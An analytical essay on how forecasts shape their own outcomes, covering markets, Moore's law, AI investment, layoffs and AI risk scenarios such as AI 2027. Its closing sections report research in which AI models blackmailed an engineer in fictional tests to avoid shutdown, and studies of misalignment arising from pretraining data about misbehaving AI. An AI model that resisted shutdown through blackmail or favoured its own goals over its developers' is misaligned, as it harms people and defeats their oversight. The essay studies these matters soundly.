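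A consultant who kept publishing the upper figure would have been exactly right every year until then. Even after that, the failure would not be obvious at once. Suppose G drops to 9.9 and stays there, and the consultant starts at 5 and publishes each year's outcome as the next forecast. The first three outcomes are 4.95, 4.90 and 4.85, and each of the first ten forecasts is within 2% of the result. After twenty years the outcome is still 2.9, but five years later it is only 0.15. If G drops to 9 instead, the market almost disappears within eight years. So a small drop in G can cause a sudden collapse many years later.

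Construction would not recover just because the cause of the collapse was reversed. If credit became cheap again and G returned to 12, a forecast of zero would still come true. Building could resume only after someone persuaded the firms to believe a forecast above 2.7.

### Why accuracy gives no warning

In a hypothetical second city, the council builds every charging point itself, and happens to build 9,300 one year, 7,800 a few years later and then 5,000. A consultant there who has seen the council's plans would publish the same forecasts as the consultant in the first city and be right just as often. The track records wouldn't show that the forecasts held up the market in the first city and only described a building programme in the second. The difference would appear only if somebody changed the forecast. When G is 12, a forecast of 2 would lead to about 1,700 charging points in the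 first city, but the council in the second would still build 9,300.

The philosopher Matthew Kopec argues that predictions that affect their own targets cause serious problems for anyone who treats the results as evidence for or against the theory behind them. In the first city, for example, the consultant may have believed that the forecast was right because drivers love electric cars. Each correct forecast would have seemed to support this theory, even if it was false.

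Hospitals face a real version of the problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the estimate is high, the patient may die as a result, and the death then goes into the records as a correct prediction. A good fit was equally uninformative in the options market, where prices stayed close to the formula until shortly before the 1987 crash. However, nobody has shown that the market had a response curve like the first city's.

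### What sudden failure requires

Three things together produce the collapse in the first city. The response must allow several fixed points, so that the outcome can move from one to another. Its slope must be above 1 over part of its range, since a continuous response whose slope is always below 1 has only one fixed point. Finally, something must gradually weaken the conditions that sustain the upper fixed point. Driving on the left has the first two features but not the third, because nothing gradually weakens a driver's reasons for keeping to the same side as everyone else. The council's budget for the original charging-point market could decline for a long time, but that market has only one fixed point and would shrink in proportion.

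*Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025), a study of a model that physicists first used for magnets, lists three ways in which a system can tip. Slow drift can make its stable state disappear, as in the table. A random shock can push it past the tipping point while the stable state still exists, or conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. Drift also makes shocks more dangerous. When G is 12, a scare would have to cut the firms' expectations from 9.3 to below 2.7 to destroy the market, but when G is 10.2, a cut from 6.1 to 4 would be enough.

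The last column of the table shows that when G is 12, more than half of a small error disappears with each revision, but errors last longer as G approaches 10. An observer might therefore get a warning by watching how quickly outcomes recover after a minor upset, instead of how accurate the forecasts are. Climate scientists look for similar signs of lost resilience. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, warn that it is hard to turn such trends into skilful forecasts. The forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue, name a period within which the event should happen so that others can check the prediction, and weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed one. A false alarm could do great harm in a market that depends on confidence. If the firms in the first city believed a public warning that the market was about to collapse,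 they would stop building, and the market would collapse.

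## Forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects

Moore's law is the obvious precedent for the idea that predictions of AI progress could help bring that progress about. Chipmakers planned around this published forecast for decades, and no collapse like that of the imaginary charging-point market followed.

### How Moore's law became a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed while writing a magazine article that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. With only five data points, he extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000. He recalled in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that he had no feeling for how precise the forecast was and had mainly wanted to argue that chips would make electronics cheap. It turned out to be quite accurate.

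Moore's law owes part of its later reputation to revision. Mollick (2006) shows that people have used the name for a succession of different laws as the industry changed. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980, because he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave designers little room for further gains. That chip failed because natural background radiation disrupted it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore had also left the years 1965 to 1968 off his graph, since no product from those years came close to the most complex that factories could make. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two magazines in 1977 without that explanation, so readers saw an apparently unbroken record of steady growth.

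Moore doubted that anybody planned their business around his law in its first ten years. If he remembered correctly, the law was not performative in that period. Chipmakers began planning around it later, when they had standardised their products and faced strong Japanese competitors. Moore thought the law had helped those competitors more than anything else he did, because once they saw that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next. By 1994 the American industry's trade association was using the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and by 1997 Intel alone was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research. This use of the law was effective, and probably Barnesian, since a firm that expected its rivals to keep pace with the law had a reason to spend enough to keep pace too.

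The size of the law's effect is harder to judge. Components per chip doubled every year when nobody was planning around the law, and memory chips took about 26 months to double when many firms were, so the law can't have created the exponential growth. It may have made the growth steadier, because Mollick finds that earlier versions of the law lasted only a few years before they were revised, while the later one held for almost two decades. But standard products and stable manufacturing methods would also have made progress steadier. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, asks whether the improvement was inevitable, and there is no chip industry that developed without the law to compare.

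Moore's law gives little support to the last of the five premises, that reliance makes a match fragile. Moore expected progress to end eventually as components approached the size of atoms, but engineers could foresee that limit many years in advance.

### Forecasts and spending on AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) says that shared forecasts of AI could be useful in the way Moore's law was, by helping people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation. They could also spread mistakes, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. The report, drafted mostly by language models, does not estimate how much forecasts have sped up AI so far.

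Moore's law gave every chipmaker a number to reach by a given year, so Intel could aim at the next memory chip. An AI company can't use a forecast of human-level AI in the same way, because the forecast gives only a date, and that date depends heavily on how human-level AI is defined. In the large survey of AI researchers that RAND cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

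Forecasters often predict AI progress as scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and companies can aim for those scores. A forecast can therefore help make itself come true, but perhaps only in the measurements, as when chemists adjusted their methods to agree with Dalton. RAND's researchers warn that high scores can come from test questions that leaked into the training data or from tuning for one test. They mention a version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for a public leaderboard, which differed substantially from the version it released.

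Investment is the more important channel through which forecasts affect AI progress. In February 2025 CNBC reported that the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion that year. Companies need some forecast of demand to decide whether to build a data centre, so this spending is at least a case of generic performativity. It is also a case of effective performativity, because AI companies use the chips it buys to train and run their systems.

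As a rough calculation, suppose that computing power triples every year, that progress depends on nothing else, and that a confident forecast persuades investors to pay for twice as much computing power each year as they otherwise would. AI companies then reach every level of capability about seven and a half months early, the time computing power takes to double at that rate. If investors would have paid for only a ninth as much without the forecast, the gain is two years. Nobody knows how much they would have paid for, so the size of the effect is unknown.

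If a forecast attracts extra spending on AI, capabilities arrive sooner, which moves the outcome towards the forecast if it was too early and away from it if it was too late. For example, suppose human-level AI would otherwise have arrived in 2045. If a forecast with a median date of 2047 attracts enough money to bring it in 2035, the forecast's error grows from two years to twelve.

RAND's researchers treat investment as one of the most reliable signals of when advanced AI will arrive, since investors are risking their own money. They think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But their account of how forecasts attract funding weakens both arguments. Suppose one forecaster publishes a date of 2032 and investors respond by building data centres. A second forecaster sees the construction and moves their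 date from 2036 to 2033, and the first takes this as independent support, so the same belief is counted twice. RAND's researchers don't measure how much of the agreement arose this way, and some of it surely reflects real improvements in what AI systems can do.

### Outcomes that outran the forecasts

If published forecasts had steered AI progress, outcomes should have been close to them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The table gives some of the results. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record at predicting geopolitical events, and annualised revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a year.

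| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
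| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Large effect on GDP or employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

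Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. Forecast errors were less uniform over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual score of 40.7%. It was too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 on a test of hacking skills.

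These results are strong evidence that the typical forecast did not pull progress towards itself. A forecast of 32% can't explain a score of 94%, and any pull towards it would have lowered the score. Todd explains his own errors more simply, saying that progress had sped up in 2024 and he had assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The scorecard is consistent with a different set of forecasts having influenced progress. Todd found that mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. These leaders also decide how much their companies spend and persuade investors to pay for it. Their forecasts could therefore have pushed progress beyond what everyone else expected and most of the way to what they had predicted.

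Company leaders could have forecast just as well without any such influence, because they see their own systems before the public does. Moore had the same advantage in 1965, when the last point on his graph was a chip that his employer had not yet released. He estimated that his position gave him a head start of a year or two. A company leader's forecast can also be partly a plan, as when the head of a laboratory predicts a better model next year and then funds its development. Researchers could separate influence from good information by comparing leaders' forecasts about their own products with their forecasts about things they know well but don't control, such as their suppliers' results.

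Todd's advice to allow company leaders six to 18 months is sensible for a reader who wants to know what will happen. Following it also builds trust in the way the fourth premise describes. An investor who does so will give the next optimistic forecast more weight, but cannot tell how much of the last one came true because investors believed it.

### Jobs cut in advance

Many employers have acted on forecasts of what AI will do to work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, surveyed 1,006 executives around the world. Of these, 39% said their companies had made low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use.

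McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), by contrast, found fewer workforce reductions than survey respondents had expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39% in 2026.

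The two surveys asked different questions, which may help explain why 60% of one group had cut staff in anticipation of AI while only 14% of the other saw AI reduce their workforce. A company that dismisses a hundred clerks because it expects AI to do their work, and then hires a hundred engineers, could answer yes to the first survey and "little change" to the second. Some executives may also blame AI for ordinary cuts. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, an article in the Work Forward newsletter, quotes the columnist Robert Armstrong, who thinks this sounds better than admitting to protecting profit margins. McKinsey's question about total headcount is the better guide to employment, and on that measure the 2025 forecast clearly was not self-fulfilling. It may still have had some effect, since the figure might have been lower than 14% if nobody had expected AI to replace anyone.

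The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these cuts, according to a Chinese report on the same data, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is about a fifth of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. It is also equal to less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million employees in the United States.

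The monthly figures for job cuts that employers blame on AI seem to reflect corporate planning more than the replacement of workers by machines. These cuts rose more than sixteenfold between October and November, too large a jump to be explained by one month's improvement in AI systems. In November, Procter & Gamble announced a plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, which amounts to a forecast of what automation will allow.

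Forecasts of mass unemployment do not yet appear to be coming true in the US national figures. *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but that the unemployment rate fell to 4%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed finance chiefs and found little sign that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected cuts and smaller ones expected modest gains.

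Work Forward argues that job cuts could become self-fulfilling, because frightened workers spend less and companies then need fewer of them. A recession can begin like this, but the article relies on a general fall in consumer confidence, which it also links to inflation and political unrest. It doesn't isolate the effect of fear of AI.

Anticipatory cuts are Barnesian with respect to the claim that companies will employ fewer clerks, because they make it truer. They don't make it truer that AI will be able to do the clerks' work, which is the claim that was supposed to justify the cuts. If the AI doesn't perform as expected, the company has lost people it needs and may have to rehire them. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at large companies, and 80% reported workforce reductions, but those reductions had no correlation with higher returns (Angelo, 2026).

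Forecasts of job losses might delay the productivity gains they assume. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' reviews of their companies and found that comments about AI were much more negative than other comments. Companies whose workers disliked AI more were also less productive. The researchers infer that the hostility lowers productivity, which would make the forecasts partly self-defeating. But they found only an association, and struggling companies may have unhappier workers and worse-run AI projects.

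Work Forward reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson found a 13% fall, later 16%, in jobs for recent graduates in fields such as customer service and computing, and attributed it to AI. Two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, replied that half of the losses had appeared by June 2023, only about six months after ChatGPT's launch. They thought it implausible that companies across the economy had redesigned their work so quickly. Expectations about AI might explain the early losses, because companies can stop hiring in response to a forecast much faster than they can install software. The end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic might also explain them, and the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

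### Choosing a career

Students have to forecast the job market years ahead, and their choices can affect whether the forecast comes true. Suppose 100 people a year train as programmers, and economists correctly expect that AI will soon leave jobs for only 80 of them, so a fifth would be unemployed. If 25 students read the forecast and train for something else, the remaining 75 all find work and the unemployment forecast turns out wrong. If employers then fill the five empty posts with AI and never advertise them again, only 75 programming jobs remain, so the students' choices have also made the profession shrink more than forecast.

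In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made a well-known forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. Hospitals kept training radiologists, and American programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. If students and hospitals had followed his advice, there would now be a shortage of radiologists, and patients might have had to rely on AI whether or not it was good enough.

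Even a clear fall in applications to computing courses would not show that forecasts had caused it, because students can see for themselves that companies are advertising fewer junior jobs. Researchers would need to compare students who had seen the forecasts with similar students who hadn't, for instance by showing an expert's prediction to a randomly chosen half of a year group and recording which courses each half chose.

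### A scenario that moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has displaced so many white-collar workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. The introduction called it "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, or less than 2%, and only 27% of shares rose. That afternoon DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the essay the primary reason for the fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

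The economist Paul Krugman was more cautious, writing in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay "may have played a role" and pointing out that it contained no new facts. Investors also had other reasons to be nervous, since President Trump had just imposed new tariffs after losing a Supreme Court case over his earlier ones, and people feared an American attack on Iran. Given the timing, the essay probably had some effect on prices, which would be effective performativity, but any estimate of how much of the fall it explains would be a guess.

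A lower share price is a new forecast of a company's future profits. Citrini's main example was the delivery company DoorDash, which it imagined losing its business to dozens of cheap competitors that programmers had built with AI. Investors who sell DoorDash's shares because they believe this don't make AI any better at building competitors. Their selling would make the scenario more likely only through later steps, such as companies postponing investment or households spending less because their savings had shrunk. A Fortune article (2026) warned that panics of this kind could slow the world economy.

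Krugman doubted the scenario's later steps. He argued that people who lose their jobs or investments to AI will spend less, but AI that makes goods cheaper leaves other people with more to spend. He thought the losses could cause a recession only if the people who suffered them were deeply in debt, and he saw no evidence that they were. The trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal within days, according to another Fortune article (2026). Nine months later, unemployment is at 4% and the essay has not noticeably moved the economy towards its scenario, so there are no grounds yet for calling it Barnesian.

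### Could the spending stop suddenly?

Of the four channels, investment comes closest to meeting the conditions for a sudden failure. Companies sign long contracts and borrow money because they expect demand to grow. Their spending helps AI improve, which supports that expectation.

A company can run into trouble even while demand is rising quickly, if it has signed contracts that depend on a forecast of faster growth. Suppose a data-centre operator earned $50 million last year and forecasts $100 million this year. It commits to paying $60 million a year to lenders, chip suppliers and the electricity network, and expects $25 million of other costs, which would leave a profit of $15 million. If revenue comes in at $80 million, it has grown by 60%, but the operator is $5 million short of covering its bills. When it cancels its orders, its suppliers miss their own forecasts, and they may have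 borrowed too.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that share prices were especially exposed if expectations about AI became less optimistic. Krugman notes that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. Investors in that boom were right that the internet would change commerce, but many lost their money because they expected the change to happen sooner.

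Electricity networks also depend on forecasts of AI growth, because their owners have to build years before customers arrive. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to roughly double their electricity use by 2030, mainly because of AI. Developers may drop some of their planned projects, so a network company that based its forecast on all of them could build too much, and its other customers might have to pay for the unused lines.

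Shortages also limit the damage. If developers have to wait for chips or grid connections, a more optimistic forecast produces few extra data centres, just as the response in the charging-point market levelled off when firms ran out of electricians. The slope of the response is then low, which makes a collapse less likely. However, shortages also give companies a reason to sign longer contracts earlier, before they know how much they will need. In the meantime, an energy shock could make data centres more expensive to run. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* stresses the "profound uncertainty" that the Hormuz crisis has created.

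Defenders of the spending reply that customers are already paying for AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 about five months early. *AI 2027*, a scenario most readers thought aggressive, had the largest AI company's revenue reaching $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. This is good evidence against a collapse to nothing. A forecast of zero came true in the charging-point market because nobody wanted an isolated charging point, but a program that saves an engineer a day's work is useful whether or not anyone else buys it. If confidence failed, spending would probably drop to a level that existing demand could support, which could still bankrupt an operator with heavy debts.

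Revenue is weaker evidence of how much spending would fall, because many customers are also acting on forecasts. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, surveyed financial executives and reported that 80% of companies would invest in AI during 2026. John Graham, who helped run the survey, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives described were more a wish than a fact and were "not really showing up yet in revenue". Companies that have measured what AI saves them will probably keep paying for it after a series of pessimistic forecasts, but those that bought it for fear of falling behind may not. Separate renewal rates for these two groups would therefore be better evidence than total revenue of how much spending would continue if companies lost confidence in AI.

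## Forecasts of AI risk

People who forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe usually hope that someone will prevent it, while those who forecast that it will raise profits usually hope to be right. If someone does prevent the catastrophe, the forecast turns out to be wrong, like the flood warning that led a town to raise its levee. But a frightening forecast can also lead people to do things that make a disaster more likely.

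Karl Marx's forecast of a workers' revolution led some people to resist it and others to pursue it. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, thinks Marx underestimated the ruling classes by expecting them to do nothing to avert a bloody revolution. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that movements inspired by Marx acted on his theory by trying to make the revolution happen.

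### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean the tendency to assume that people will do little to prevent a disaster they would in fact work hard to avoid. He suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. The other is that forecasters confuse predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what they expect if nobody acts).

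Some forecasters may have a reason to blur the difference between what would happen if no one acted and what is likely to happen, all things considered. People expect someone to act, so a warning about what would happen otherwise alarms few of them. A high overall chance of disaster is more alarming. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, describes climate scientists in this position. Their forecasts have encouraged investment in green technology, which makes the worst outcomes unlikely, but they worry that saying so would weaken the alarm that drives the investment.

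Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident in the next ten years is 30% if governments do nothing, and governments take precautions that cut the risk by one percentage point for every two points in a published forecast. A forecast of 30% then cuts the risk to 15%. A forecast of 20% cuts it to 20%, so 20% is the only accurate forecast, but people are safer if the forecaster publishes 30%. But exaggeration can make later warnings less effective. If governments notice that the risk is usually half the forecast, and so react half as strongly, a forecast of 30% cuts the risk only to 22.5%.

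Unstated assumptions about how people will react may also explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. A forecaster who assumes governments will regulate AI strictly will estimate a lower risk than one who assumes they won't, even if both agree about the technology. If each forecaster estimated the risk under both assumptions, readers could see where they differ.

People do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, and Schubert thinks this is more likely when the disaster is hard to see coming or arrives too fast for anyone to react, when voters care more about other things, when the people who need to act are in conflict or are leaving the work to others, or when the technical problem is harder than it looked. He suggests that human-level AI may be hard to see coming. Most of the other conditions could apply to AI too, since progress is fast and companies and countries are competing. The conditions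 fit Y2K much less well, because programmers knew the exact date on which computers that stored years as two digits might fail, and each organisation could repair its own. Successful responses to problems like Y2K are therefore weak grounds for optimism about AI.

Nobody has measured how common sleepwalk bias is. Readers of Schubert's post replied with counterexamples, such as the summer of 1914, when diplomats had more than a month to prevent a war and failed. One reader pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which would be hard to collect.

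### Telling a good warning from a false alarm

When a forecast disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that the precautions worked, and critics can say that there was never any danger. To tell who is right, people have to look at the hazard separately from the damage. If a town raised its levee after a flood warning and the river then rose above the levee's old height, the warning was right even though the town stayed dry. A programmer could have tested a Y2K warning by running an unrepaired copy of the software with the clock set to 2000.

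Some AI researchers can make this comparison directly. A small flaw in the data used to train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can make the model misaligned, acting in ways its developers don't want across many situations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system read training data and forecast such failures before anyone trained a model on it. They removed the examples behind the forecasts and trained models on the rest. In most cases these models gave better answers on a multiple-choice test of alignment, which suggests many of the warnings were right. The benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

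In a larger example, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional emergencies, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the way it trains its Claude models in response, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in the same tests. The older models did fail the tests, but this doesn't show whether any of them would have blackmailed a real engineer.

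Forecasters of a global catastrophe can't compare two versions of the world in this way, but they can make their claims easier to check by stating in advance what signs of danger they expect to see even if the precautions work. Otherwise they can treat every year without a catastrophe as evidence that the precautions worked.

### How a forecast can start a race

Suppose two companies each plan to finish a powerful AI system in three years and to spend the last of those years on safety tests. Analysts then forecast that company B will finish in two years. Company A believes them and drops its tests to avoid coming second. B sees A speeding up and drops its own. Both finish in two years, so the forecast comes true, although B had planned to take three. The forecast has also made an accident more likely, because neither company has tested its system.

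The two companies could instead have responded to the forecast by agreeing to slow down. But an agreement requires each to trust the other, while either can speed up on its own. A forecast that a rival is about to win is therefore more likely to be self-confirming than a flood forecast, which gives everyone in the town the same reason to raise the levee. This effect is separate from the investment that optimistic forecasts attract.

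*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of such a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China are racing to build the most advanced AI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its AI systems take over its research. An oversight committee then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone, and in the "slowdown" ending, people settle the solar system.

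The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within a few weeks, as well as talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said on Ross Douthat's podcast that he had read the scenario. When Douthat mentioned the arms race and asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance replied, "I don't know. That's a good question." *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, quotes this exchange and argues that people have generally understood the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI.

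Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They also hoped it would start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI at Anthropic, thought that aiming for accuracy was itself the problem. She objected that the scenario's precise narrative and its emphasis on its authors' forecasting credentials made the outcome look inevitable, and that it was hard to find points where people could intervene. *Hyperstition*, an essay on self-fulfilling predictions, quotes her as saying that these choices make the scenario "more likely to come to pass". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast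 about the dispute, she said that a friend who worked in AI safety had found the scenario discouraging. Even a reviewer who praised the scenario, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), called the race ending the only realistic one.

According to Huang on the podcast, Kokotajlo replied that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said that policy recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought that Kokotajlo underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations with the scenario. The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* and proposals for regulation in the United States more than a year after the scenario.

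Huang is right that a forecaster with a million readers, including the vice-president, can't assume that a forecast will have no effect. But her claim that the scenario makes a race more likely needs evidence that someone decided to speed up because of it, and Vance's uncertainty about a pause isn't such evidence. Similar evidence is missing for a claim about *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay predicting a race to build superhuman AI. A contributor to the online discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* writes that the essay "probably caused Project Stargate to some extent", referring to the data-centre programme that companies launched at the White House. The contributor argues that the essay helped persuade Republicans to take AI seriously, which is plausible, but the companies already had commercial reasons to build data centres.

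### The forecasts that followed *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has compared its scenario with events and revised its forecasts several times. When they published the scenario, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this figure to about 75% in July.

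The AI Futures Project's forecasts became shorter during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

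Lifland and colleagues drew their main evidence from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They had used their own model to put the chance of such a figure at less than 4%.

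The record doesn't suggest that the scenario made events match its predictions more closely. Measurable progress was well behind it for more than a year, and then AI's effect on research at one company overtook it. A race set off by the scenario would be harder to detect, because racing companies would progress faster without necessarily keeping to its dates. The new forecasts could also create a feedback loop. They rely partly on Anthropic's own figures on how far it has automated its work. Other companies that read them may conclude that they have to hurry, and their faster progress would then become evidence for the next forecast.

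Lifland and colleagues say that their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for one, in which the whole industry pauses and governments then reach an international agreement. If these measures delayed AI, the delay wouldn't prove the forecast wrong. They also argue that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished system. This weakens the case for racing, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. But a government could instead decide to guard its laboratories more closely and keep racing.

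### Learning from predictions of bad behaviour

Forecasts of AI risk can also affect AI systems even if nobody acts on the forecasts. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, behave well and solve problems. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that a model trained to predict essays about how powerful AI will have bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals.

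Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text after a keyword filter had removed most documents about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented articles and stories, about 1% of the total. AI systems in these documents behaved badly at important moments in one version's training data and well in the other's.

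The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They drew one scenario from *AI 2027* itself, asking the model whether it would design its successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles and podcasts about AI, but not those in a second set, drawn from an AI safety textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

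| Text used in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results only weakly support the fear that pessimistic writing about AI makes AI behave worse. Adding millions of documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action by 6 points, to 51%, on the questions the documents covered, and did not raise it on other questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so this is little evidence that the model learned to imitate the AI in the documents. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the researchers also removed neutral and hopeful discussion, so the pessimistic text may not be responsible.

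After the researchers gave all four models the same post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

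Both effects were weaker in a larger model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then extensively on reasoning problems, with no safety training. On the original questions, the results followed the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In tests of ordinary conversation, models that had read about badly behaved AI did as well as or better than a model that had read neither kind of document. In tests of carrying out tasks, the documents made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that reading about misbehaviour of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid it.

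Kutasov and colleagues found a clearer benefit from documents about good behaviour. They suspected that Claude fell back on what it had learned from science fiction when its safety training hadn't prepared it for a situation. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate in their test from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. Anthropic now uses such documents in training its models.

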